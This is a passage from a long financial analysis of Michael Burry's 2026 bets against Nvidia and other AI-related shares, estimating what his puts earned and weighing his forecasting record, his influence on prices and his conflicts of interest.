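Eight days later, on Friday, November 20, Burry began closing his own bets. By late morning in New York he had sold half his Nvidia puts and half his chip-fund puts, the Chinese site Eastmoney reported. By the evening of November 23 he had sold three quarters of the Nvidia puts, all the chip-fund puts and half the Nasdaq-100 puts, according to a list on the Chinese finance site JRJ. A German report, *Kasse gemacht* (2026), dates most of the Nvidia sales to that Friday, before Huang's return.

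On the same Friday, Burry bought Nvidia calls for a few dollars each, with a strike price far above the market price, to hedge the puts he still held. Nvidia's shares jumped on the next trading day, and by November 25 the calls had doubled in value.

In a post on November 25, Burry wrote that he had sold the rest of his Nasdaq-100 puts. He described himself as "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning nearly all his remaining investments would gain if prices rose. The exceptions were puts on Palantir and MetLife. About 25% of his portfolio was in cash, much of it from profits on puts, according to the Chinese outlet FX168.

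Burry was putting the money into shares he considered cheap. By then he had increased his holding in the Latin American online retailer MercadoLibre by 20%, and had bought shares in the Chinese carmaker BYD and call options on the Chinese retailer JD.com. His largest investments were outside the United States because he still thought American shares were expensive.

Burry said he held so few bets on a fall mainly because options were expensive. The VIX, an index of expected price swings, had risen as the market fell. Even puts on steady companies with only a slight connection to AI were expensive, he wrote in a passage quoted by Cailianshe, a Chinese financial news service. He had bought puts in September partly because they were cheap, so selling them once they were expensive was consistent. He could have sold shares short instead, but he called that "asymmetric the wrong way", since the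 possible loss is larger than the possible gain.

Burry remained pessimistic about Nvidia and planned to bet against it again when investors were optimistic and the share price was close to $200, about a quarter above that day's price. After Huang's return, he had written on X that the company was more fragile and subservient than he had thought, according to The Korea Daily.

Burry didn't explain the MetLife puts in the post, but FX168 pointed to a possible reason. Reuters had reported in September that Minerva Investment Management, a fund that specializes in betting against companies and employs Burry as an adviser, was looking for targets that depended on private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Nothing confirms that the MetLife bet is connected to that search.

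### Which puts reached their strike prices?

A put is "in the money" when the share price is below the strike price, so its owner could exercise it at a profit before counting the premium. Of the September bets with known strike prices, only the Nvidia puts clearly reached that point.

Burry described the strike price of his Nvidia puts as in the mid-$100s. Nvidia's percentage falls imply that it closed at about $152 on November 19 and about $131 the next day. A put with a strike price of $150 would have come into the money on November 20, the day he started selling. Three days later Nvidia closed at around $172, which would have put it out of the money again.

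The Nasdaq-100 came close to the strike price of Burry's earlier puts, which in September he had given only as somewhere in the 24,000s. The index fell 20%, from a close of about 31,100 on October 6 to roughly 24,900 at its low on November 25. The puts he added on November 12 were about 20% below the market at the time, which implies a strike price near 22,000. The index would have had to fall about another 12% from its low to reach that price.

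Micron almost certainly stayed well above the $500 strike price. It traded at $1,065 in late September. To end November 20 at $500 after losing 24% in a week, it would have needed to trade at about $660 on November 13, 38% below its September price. The VanEck chip fund fell 14% in the month to November 13.

Burry sold the puts well before they expired, so even those still out of the money could have made a profit. Press reports omit the sale prices, but the standard formula for valuing options gives a rough estimate of the gains. It uses the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the yearly price swings that traders expect. The next table assumes an interest rate of 4%. The expected swings are guesses, set higher for November because traders were nervous.

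| Put | When bought | When sold | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $150, September 2027 | share at $208, expected swings of 40% | November 20: share at $140, swings of 55% | from $6 to $31 |
| The same put, sold one trading day later | share at $208, expected swings of 40% | November 23: share at $172, swings of 50% | from $6 to $17 |
| Nasdaq-100, 22,000, April 2027 | index at 27,500, expected swings of 30% | November 25: index at 25,500, swings of 38% | from $250 to $800 |

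The estimated purchase price of the Nvidia put is about 3% of the share price, the same proportion Burry said he paid in April. If the other assumptions are roughly right, he made around five times his money on the Nvidia puts he sold on the Friday. By Monday evening, those puts would have lost nearly half their value. His Nasdaq-100 puts could have tripled in value in two weeks without the index ever falling below their strike price.

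Burry sold his puts after a steep fall in stocks, when puts were expensive, which is a sensible habit. But he could not have known that Nvidia would reinstate Huang over the weekend, so how much better he did by selling on Friday rather than Monday was luck.

### What became of the Micron and Oracle puts

Burry held puts on Micron and Oracle on September 28 and had none on November 25. He must have sold them in those eight weeks, and his profit or loss depends heavily on when.

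The Korea Daily, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that in October Burry moved most of his bets against individual companies into puts on the Nasdaq-100 and a semiconductor fund. If those bets included his Micron and Oracle puts, he sold them before the worst of the fall and probably made little money on them or even lost some. The list of his sales up to November 23 fits this account, because it names Nvidia but neither Micron nor Oracle.

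Burry may have regretted selling the Oracle puts. According to Ehsan, Oracle's shares had fallen 44% in 2026 by the end of November. They had ended 2025 at about $195, so they were now worth around $109. Some of Burry's older Oracle puts, which expired in January 2027, had strike prices in the low-to-mid $100s. Those above $109 would have been in the money.

However, Burry was still betting on a fall. The money he moved into the chip fund was a bet against Micron and its competitors, and one company's good quarter is less likely to reverse a fall in a fund than in that company's own stock. He gave up a larger possible gain on the right company for a better chance of some gain.

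### How each bet turned out

The table separates what Burry or the press reported from what follows only indirectly.

| Bet | Known | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia puts | three quarters sold by November 23, most of them on November 20 | a large gain on those; the rest sold by November 25, for less if after Huang's return |
| Chip-fund puts (SMH) | a quarter sold on November 5, some bought back on November 12, all sold by November 23 | a gain overall |
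| Nasdaq-100 puts | doubled on November 12, half sold by November 23, the rest by November 25 | a gain, without reaching the strike price of the puts added in November |
| Caterpillar | cut by 75% in early November | the rest closed by November 25; result unclear |
| Micron puts | none left on November 25 | probably sold in October, far from the strike price; a small gain or a loss |
| Oracle puts | none left on November 25 | probably sold in October; result unclear |
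| Nebius puts | none left on November 25 | probably sold in October; result unclear |
| Palantir puts | still held on November 25 | no final result until he sells them or they expire in 2027 |
| Nvidia calls bought on November 20 | doubled by November 25, still held | – |

Burry's statement that much of his cash came from puts is the best evidence that the bets made money overall. It does not show how much they made, or whether the gains covered his losses from earlier in the year on puts and short sales.

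### Does the fall confirm Burry's argument?

AI shares fell, as Burry had predicted, but he had expected overbuilding and tighter credit to cause the fall. Several things happened in November that he had not predicted, and some could have caused a fall even if the AI build-out were sound.

News reports from the time support Burry. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the selloff began with doubts about whether the spending would pay off, and the Associated Press listed the same doubt first among investors' worries. But such explanations are partly guesswork, because investors don't have to give a reason when they sell, so the order of events is more informative.

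Chip shares' 12% fall came a week before Huang resigned, so his departure can't explain it. Bomey's figures suggest that more than half of Nvidia's losses also came before the scandal around Huang broke. The company had lost more than $2 trillion by November 25, nearly $1 trillion of it after the scandal broke. The affair may have mattered more for the Nasdaq-100, which Bomey reported had fallen nearly 12% since Huang's exit, but that period also included Anthropic's listing and bad news on inflation.

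AMD and Broadcom rose when Huang left Nvidia, but both fell by double digits the following week, as did Micron. If investors had been worried only about Nvidia's management, its rivals should have kept their gains. Investors seem to have gone from doubting one company to doubting the whole industry, which is closer to what Burry expected.

On November 23, however, Nvidia rebounded by roughly $1 trillion because Huang got his job back, although nothing about data centres, debt or customers had changed over the weekend. A good part of the previous week's fall must therefore have been about Huang. When the shares fell again on the next two days, investors may have been returning to their doubts about AI or reacting to the way he came back. Both probably played a part, but share prices alone don't show how much each mattered.

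The elections are harder to rule out as a cause, since chip shares fell 12% two days after them. The Democrats' victories raised the prospect of more regulation and even of halts to data-centre construction. A halt would cut orders for Nvidia's chips, as a glut would, but it would also prevent some of the overbuilding Burry warned about. Shareholders who sold because they feared regulation were therefore not agreeing with him, even though their sales raised the value of his puts.

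High interest rates partly fit Burry's argument, because they tighten the credit that he said the boom depended on. Oracle and CoreWeave, which borrow heavily, were down 44% and 38% for the year by the end of November. But Burry had expected lenders to turn against AI companies in particular, and the Associated Press attributed high rates partly to the war with Iran. The inflation report of November 25 also made it more likely that the Federal Reserve would raise rates further. Some lenders did turn against AI companies, as the rising price of insuring those companies' debt shows, but a general rise in rates would have hurt borrowers anyway.

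The biggest weakness in the case for Burry is that the business results he predicted had not appeared by the end of November. Share prices had fallen, but Nvidia's sales were still rising and the hyperscalers still planned to spend more in 2027. Burry himself wrote on November 12 that he expected chip companies' earnings to decline over the next couple of years.

Share prices often fall before profits do, so this order of events doesn't count against Burry. But investors also sell because they expect slumps that never come. The fall made him money and showed that AI shares were vulnerable to several kinds of bad news. A hyperscaler cutting its orders for lack of paying customers would be much stronger evidence of a bubble.

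## How reliable are Burry's predictions, and do they move share prices?

In May 2026 Burry published a newsletter post about the boy who cried wolf. He called himself "a meme for the number of times I have called a crash" and listed the calls he believes he got right. They were the crashes of 2000 and 2007, a fall he predicted in 2019 that COVID helped cause, the collapse of "meme stocks" (shares that small investors had bid up on social media) in 2021, and bank shares in 2023. Some of these calls are easy to check, as are several he left out.

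### Bets and warnings before the AI trades

Scion's 13F filings make some of Burry's bets checkable. If a put appears in one quarter's filing but not in the next, he must have sold it, exercised it or let it expire in between. The table compares the puts in InsiderSet's list with share prices at the end of each quarter. It also includes two bets or warnings that were public at the time, described in Stocktwits' *Michael Burry Shares His Formative Investing Journey* and CMC Markets' *Why Is ‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Betting on AI?*

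| Date | What Burry said or held | What happened next | How sure the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | bets against Amazon | shares down about 90% by autumn 2001 | right about the direction; profit unknown |
| June 30, 2021 | puts on 1.08 million Tesla shares | up 14% by September 30, when the puts were gone | probably a loss |
| March 31, 2022 | puts on 206,000 Apple shares | down 22% by June 30, when the puts were gone | probably a gain |
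| January 31, 2023 | the message "Sell" on X | S&P 500 up 17% by the end of the year | wrong, as he admitted |
| June 30, 2023 | puts on 2 million shares each of an S&P 500 fund and a Nasdaq-100 fund | both down 3–4% by September 30, when the puts were gone | unclear |
| September 30, 2023 | puts on 100,000 shares of the semiconductor fund SOXX | up 22% by December 31, when the puts were gone | probably a loss |
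| March 31, 2025 | puts on 900,000 Nvidia shares | up 46% by June 30, when the puts were gone | unclear |

The bet against Amazon has the best evidence behind it, because the San Francisco Chronicle reported it a month before technology shares peaked. Burry opened Scion Capital that November and went on shorting technology companies. The fund gained 55% in 2001 and 16% in 2002, while the S&P 500 fell 11.9% and 22.1%. Short sales probably don't explain all of those gains. According to Wikipedia's article on Burry, Scion also gained 50% in 2003, when the market rose, so the cheap shares he bought must have produced much of its return.

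Burry was right that Tesla shares and long-term US government bonds would fall, but he was early and seems to have earned little or nothing from either bet. In October 2021 he said he was no longer short Tesla, whose shares were then about a quarter above their price at the end of June. By the end of 2022 they were 46% below that June price, after adjusting for a stock split. The June 2021 filing also included puts on a fund of long-term US government bonds. Those puts were gone by September, when the fund's price had barely moved, but by the end of 2022 it had fallen about 30%.

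The "Sell" message of January 2023 is his clearest failure. The S&P 500 stood at about 4,077 that day. It dipped when several US banks failed in March, but had returned to roughly the same level by the end of that month, when he wrote that he had been wrong. *The S&P 500 just hit a new high* (Kollmeyer, 2026) puts the index at 7,737 in early August 2026, and the index rose further before falling in the autumn. Someone who sold in January 2023 and stayed out would have missed a gain of at least 65%, even measured at the index's low on November 20, 2026.

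Critics have been too hard on Burry about his 2023 index puts. He had closed them by the end of September. TheStreet Pro called them a "disastrous decision" because the S&P 500 had gained about 66% since that August, but nearly all of that gain came after he closed them. The puts may have made or lost a little, depending on their strike prices and the day he sold.

The Nvidia puts of early 2025 could also have made or lost money. Nvidia fell from $108 to below $95 in early April, when new US tariffs frightened investors, and then climbed to $158 by the end of June. If Burry sold in the first days of April, he probably made money. In the three months to June, he bought calls on Meta and ASML and switched from puts to calls on the Chinese retailers Alibaba and JD.com. Because he changes his mind this fast, a 13F is a poor guide to his views by the time the public reads it.

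### Did reporters invent his predictions?

"Every other time I supposedly called a crash, I had said nothing at all," Burry wrote in the May post, and he blamed misread filings for the rest. He is right that the filing listing his index puts was misread as a $1.6 billion bet. Pringle (2023), in *‘The Big Short’ investor Michael Burry is betting against...*, pointed out at the time that the filing did not show what he had paid for them. His firm had managed only $233.3 million at the end of the previous year.

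Burry's Tesla puts had a notional value of $731 million, and Electrek warned in 2026 that reports had long overstated his bets against the company. DePorre (2026) made the opposite error in *‘Big Short’ Michael Burry Shorts the AI Trade*, writing that Burry had never bet against Tesla before that summer.

Burry said more than "Sell". In November 2022 he warned of an "extended multiyear recession", Fortune reported, but the US economy grew throughout 2023. A week after the "Sell" message, he compared the market to the dot-com bubble.

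His 2023 claim about bank shares is harder to score. In March, after Silicon Valley Bank failed, he saw no "true danger" of the trouble spreading, according to Fortune. Most banks did survive, but First Republic, whose shares Scion had bought that quarter, failed on May 1. Pringle reported that Scion got rid of 150,000 of the shares, though possibly not until after the collapse.

Some of his forecasts are too loosely worded to be proved wrong. On August 5, 2026, he wrote that it was "possible we are near a major top" and "possible a 1987-type fall", a reference to the day US shares lost more than a fifth of their value. He added that the new high would probably draw more money into the market, so either a rise or a fall in share prices would have been consistent with what he wrote.

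The evidence he cited that day was mixed as well. The S&P 500 had gained 5% in four trading days to reach a new high, which had happened only three times in the previous 30 years. One of those times was in March 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom. Another was in November 2020, and the index rose by more than a third over the next 14 months.

### Why one famous success says little about the next forecast

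The public started listening to Burry because his subprime bet had paid off. Thousands of investors make bold forecasts, and a few will be right by luck. Afterwards, it is hard to tell the lucky investors from the skilled ones.

Suppose 1,000 people each predict a crash. A hundred of them are skilled and get 40% of their predictions right, while the other 900 get 10% right by luck. That leaves 130 people with a famous success, of whom only 40 are skilled. On their next prediction, 16 of the skilled people and nine of the lucky ones will be right, or 19% of the 130. That is better than the 13% of the original 1,000 who were right the first time, but most of the 130 will still be wrong.

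A correct extreme prediction may even be a sign that a forecaster is less reliable. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economists in a Wall Street Journal survey who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. People who often make extreme forecasts will predict more of the rare events, but they will also be badly wrong more often in ordinary years.

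The evidence for Burry's skill goes beyond one correct prediction. He had read the mortgage bonds' filings, and he explained why the loans would fail and roughly when. He was also right in 2000. In the example above, 16 of the 25 people with two successes are skilled, although every later miss should lower that proportion. His record as a stock picker is stronger still. Scion Capital returned 489% over a period in which the S&P 500 gained less than 3%, according to Syz Group, a Swiss bank. But picking cheap shares is a different skill from timing a crash, and there is much less evidence that he can time a crash.

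Crashes are also common enough that a persistent pessimist will sometimes be right. The S&P 500 has fallen by at least 20% about once every seven years since 1950. In Burry's version of the fable, a real wolf comes at the end and nobody is listening. But an investor who sells at every false alarm misses the gains in between.

### How a correct bet against overpriced shares loses money

Well-informed traders often fail to correct a price that is too high, although in theory they should sell until it falls. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave the best-known explanation in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). The traders who spot a wrong price usually work with other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results.

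Suppose a fund has $100 million and sells short $50 million of shares that are trading at twice what they are worth. If the shares rise by half, to three times their worth, the fund loses $25 million. It now has $75 million, and buying back the shares would also take $75 million, so the bet has grown from half the fund to all of it. Then worried clients withdraw $25 million. To get the bet back down to half of the remaining $50 million, the manager has to buy back $50 million of the shares, which pushes the price up further. The fund has to close two-thirds of its bet even though the shares are more overpriced than when it made the bet.

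Burry faced similar pressure in 2006, when Scion's clients demanded their money back. He no longer has clients, so this pressure is gone.

The example also shows one way in which short selling is "asymmetric the wrong way", as Burry put it in November 2026. A short position grows as it loses money, because the share price is rising, whereas an ordinary shareholding shrinks as it loses money. Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter, adds that shares tend to rise over the long run, so a short seller needs precise timing and a lot of money.

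*Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier, explains why even traders with no clients to worry about might wait to sell. In the model, traders find out one after another that a price is too high. No single trader can sell enough to bring it down, and none knows how many others have already noticed, so each has a reason to stay invested for a while.

Suppose an overpriced share is rising 2% a month faster than other investments and would lose 30% in a crash. If the chance of a crash in the coming month is 5%, holding the share gains 0.4% on average. If the chance is 7%, holding it loses about 0.2%. A trader who is certain the share is overpriced will still keep it when the chance of a crash is 5%.

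Traders did behave this way during the dot-com boom. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel examined hedge funds' 13F filings and found that the funds had invested heavily in technology shares. On average, the funds reduced their holdings of a company before its shares collapsed. Because 13Fs leave out short sales, Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked the funds' returns, which rose and fell with technology shares. The investor Julian Robertson, who had refused to buy such shares, lost clients and announced the closure of his Tiger funds in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked.

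Burry understands the pressures that keep overpriced shares rising. In August 2026 he wrote that calm markets force some funds to borrow and buy more, because they size their holdings by how much prices swing. He had bought puts anyway. A put buyer can lose money if the shares fall only after the puts expire, just as a fund manager can if clients withdraw their money before a bet pays off.

In September he closed his December 2026 Nvidia puts, which had strike prices in the low $100s, to avoid time decay, as Long Yue reported. Suppose one had a strike price of $110. By the standard option formula, it was worth perhaps 20 cents a share in early September, with Nvidia at about $208. At the close on November 20, with Nvidia at about $131, it would have been worth around $2.70. By the close on the next trading day, after Huang's return, it would have been worth less than ten cents. (These estimates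 assume that traders expected yearly price swings of 55% in September and 70–75% in November.)

Burry was right that Nvidia's shares would fall, and even about the season, but these puts probably still lost money. Closing them was reasonable, because he would have gained much from keeping them only if he had sold within a day or two of the low.

### The share falls of July 2026

On June 30, 2026, Burry told subscribers that he had shorted Caterpillar, Nvidia, Tesla, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and the semiconductor fund SOXX, according to Investing.com's *Michael Burry bets against Tesla, Nvidia in new AI bubble short positions*. On July 2, he disclosed that he had shorted Micron. The table uses figures that FX168 took from Business Insider, which asked that week whether there was now a "Burry effect" on share prices.

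| Share or fund | When Burry disclosed a short sale | Fall over July 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | June 30 | 17% |
| SK Hynix | – | 17% |
| Micron | July 2 | 15% |
| Samsung Electronics | – | 14% |
| SOXX | June 30 | 12% |
| Caterpillar | June 30 | 11% |
| Tesla | June 30 | 6% |
| Nvidia | June 30 | nearly 3% |

The companies Burry bet against mostly didn't fall more than similar ones he left alone, as they should have if he had caused the falls. The Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell about as far as Micron, and Nvidia hardly moved. The comparison is imperfect because Burry had also criticized the two Korean companies' investment plans as "the beginning of the end" for the chip cycle.

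Micron fell more than 10% on July 1, before Burry had disclosed his short sale, and so did SanDisk, another memory company. Micron lost another 5.5% "on the news" on July 2, according to Channelchek's *Michael Burry Bets Against Micron After Its Best Quarter Ever*. But it seems to have fallen slightly less than other chip companies that day. If SOXX, a fund of chip shares, lost about as much on July 1 as a similar fund, which fell 5.4%, it must have lost roughly 7% on July 2.

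Chip companies had other bad news. DePorre wrote that Meta's shares rose nearly 9% on July 1 on reports that it planned to sell spare computing capacity. Meta is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, and if it has capacity to spare, it may need fewer new chips.

Caterpillar offers the strongest evidence that Burry moves share prices. Its shares fell nearly 7% the day after his post, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, even though the company doesn't make chips. They had risen more than 77% that year, so many owners had profits to protect. Neil Wilson, a strategist at the investment platform Saxo UK, told Business Insider that the bet was a surprise and was bound to have an effect. Sergey Glinyanov of Freedom Broker had said the bet probably wouldn't affect the shares at all. But Caterpillar sells generators to data centres, so a bad day for AI shares could have hurt it anyway.

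Burry told Business Insider that he didn't believe in a Burry effect. According to Hedgeweek, he thinks earnings expectations, monetary policy and what investors already own matter more. Susannah Streeter of the investment service Wealth Club thought he had a brief effect but mostly amplified worries investors already had. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model shows how this could happen. If many traders already think a price is too high and are waiting for one another, a public signal can prompt them to sell together, even if it tells them nothing new.

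Headlines have sometimes credited Burry with moving whole markets. After Scion's last 13F appeared in November 2025, *Markets plunge worldwide after ‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry reveals $1.1 billion...* (Edwards, 2025) linked it to a global selloff in which the Nasdaq-100 lost 2% in a day. The positions in the filing were already five weeks old and had cost a small fraction of $1.1 billion. Some people may have misread the figure and sold out of fear, but many other investors were already worried about AI share prices.

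### Do the effects of public short sellers last?

Whether short sellers move a share price seems to depend on what they publish. In *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016), Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian studied small short sellers who released detailed research on companies. Share prices fell sharply when the reports came out and kept falling over the following months. The short sellers had too little money to move the prices themselves, but their evidence persuaded shareholders to sell.

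Joshua Mitts found a different pattern in *Short and Distort* (2020), a study of 1,720 pseudonymous online attacks on mid-sized and large companies. Share prices fell and then rebounded, which suggests that many of the attacks were misleading. Authors who use pen names can switch to a new one once readers stop trusting the old one.

Burry signs his posts, so a false claim would damage his reputation. But most of his posts interpret public numbers and reveal no hidden facts about a company. In that respect they resemble television share tips. Joseph Engelberg, Caroline Sasseville and Jared Williams found in *Market Madness?* (2012) that shares recommended on Jim Cramer's show *Mad Money* jumped overnight and lost that gain over the next few months.

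The price moves after July are consistent with Burry having had a short-lived effect on share prices, or none. Nvidia was trading above the price at which he had shorted it by late August, and Micron was above his short price by late September. Caterpillar was still about 24% below his short price in late August, but other news could have explained that by then.

### What Burry gains from readers and from falling prices

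Reletter's estimate of "tens of thousands" of paying subscribers in June 2026 could mean from 10,000 to almost 100,000. At $379 a year, they would bring in between $3.8 million and $38 million annually, before Substack's 10% fee and card charges. The estimate of $9.9 million from the newsletter's first week is within that range. Burry also had nearly 2 million followers on X by July.

This income makes him less dependent on any one bet, so he can more easily wait or admit a mistake. But subscribers are paying for a famous pessimist's view of a bubble, and some would probably leave if he decided that AI shares were fairly priced.

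He also trades the shares he writes about, and usually sells before he publishes. Two days after his post on Caterpillar, its shares touched about $949, which was $112 below his selling price. Any readers who sold because of the post helped him, while those who copied the trade got a worse price than he did. There's no sign that he rushed to take the profit, and he was still betting against Caterpillar in September.

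TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reported on October 1 that Burry wanted markets to "tank hard" and stop OpenAI and Anthropic from listing their shares. He said this would benefit humanity, because the two companies would "suck up" and eventually destroy trillions of dollars of capital. He had announced his new puts on September 28, so a crash would also have made him a lot of money.

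He may well have meant it, since he had been making the same argument about wasted capital for almost a year. But his opinion also suited his financial interest, so it is weak evidence. A listing would have given the AI companies more money to spend on computing, which could have kept chip orders high until his puts expired. It would also have given him new shares to bet against, and he had already said he would short OpenAI if he could. Anthropic listed in November despite the falling market.

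Burry's best defence is that readers know about the conflict. He reports when he closes bets and often gives the price at which he sold, sometimes within a day, which is far quicker and more detailed than a 13F. In November, despite his reputation as a pessimist, he told subscribers that nearly all his investments would gain if prices rose. He has also discouraged readers from copying him. Briefs' *Michael Burry Is Shorting AI Stocks But Tells Investors To Stay Out* (2026) reported his advice in May to sell most of any holding whose price was soaring, and his warning that short selling was too costly for most people.

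His disclosures are voluntary, though, and nobody audits them. People who don't subscribe often get them second-hand. On December 1, EconoTimes' *Unverified Account Claim Links Michael Burry to Bearish Positions in 10 Stocks* described claims by an unofficial tracking account that he was betting against Apple, Costco, JPMorgan Chase and seven other companies. If the claims were true, he had changed direction within a week of his November post.

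Even subscribers rarely learn how large his bets are. Briefs quoted him in May as having a "significant leveraged short position", but by his own figures from the same month, puts and short sales made up about 9% of his portfolio. Both can be true because puts are leveraged, but the two descriptions give very different impressions of how much he was risking.
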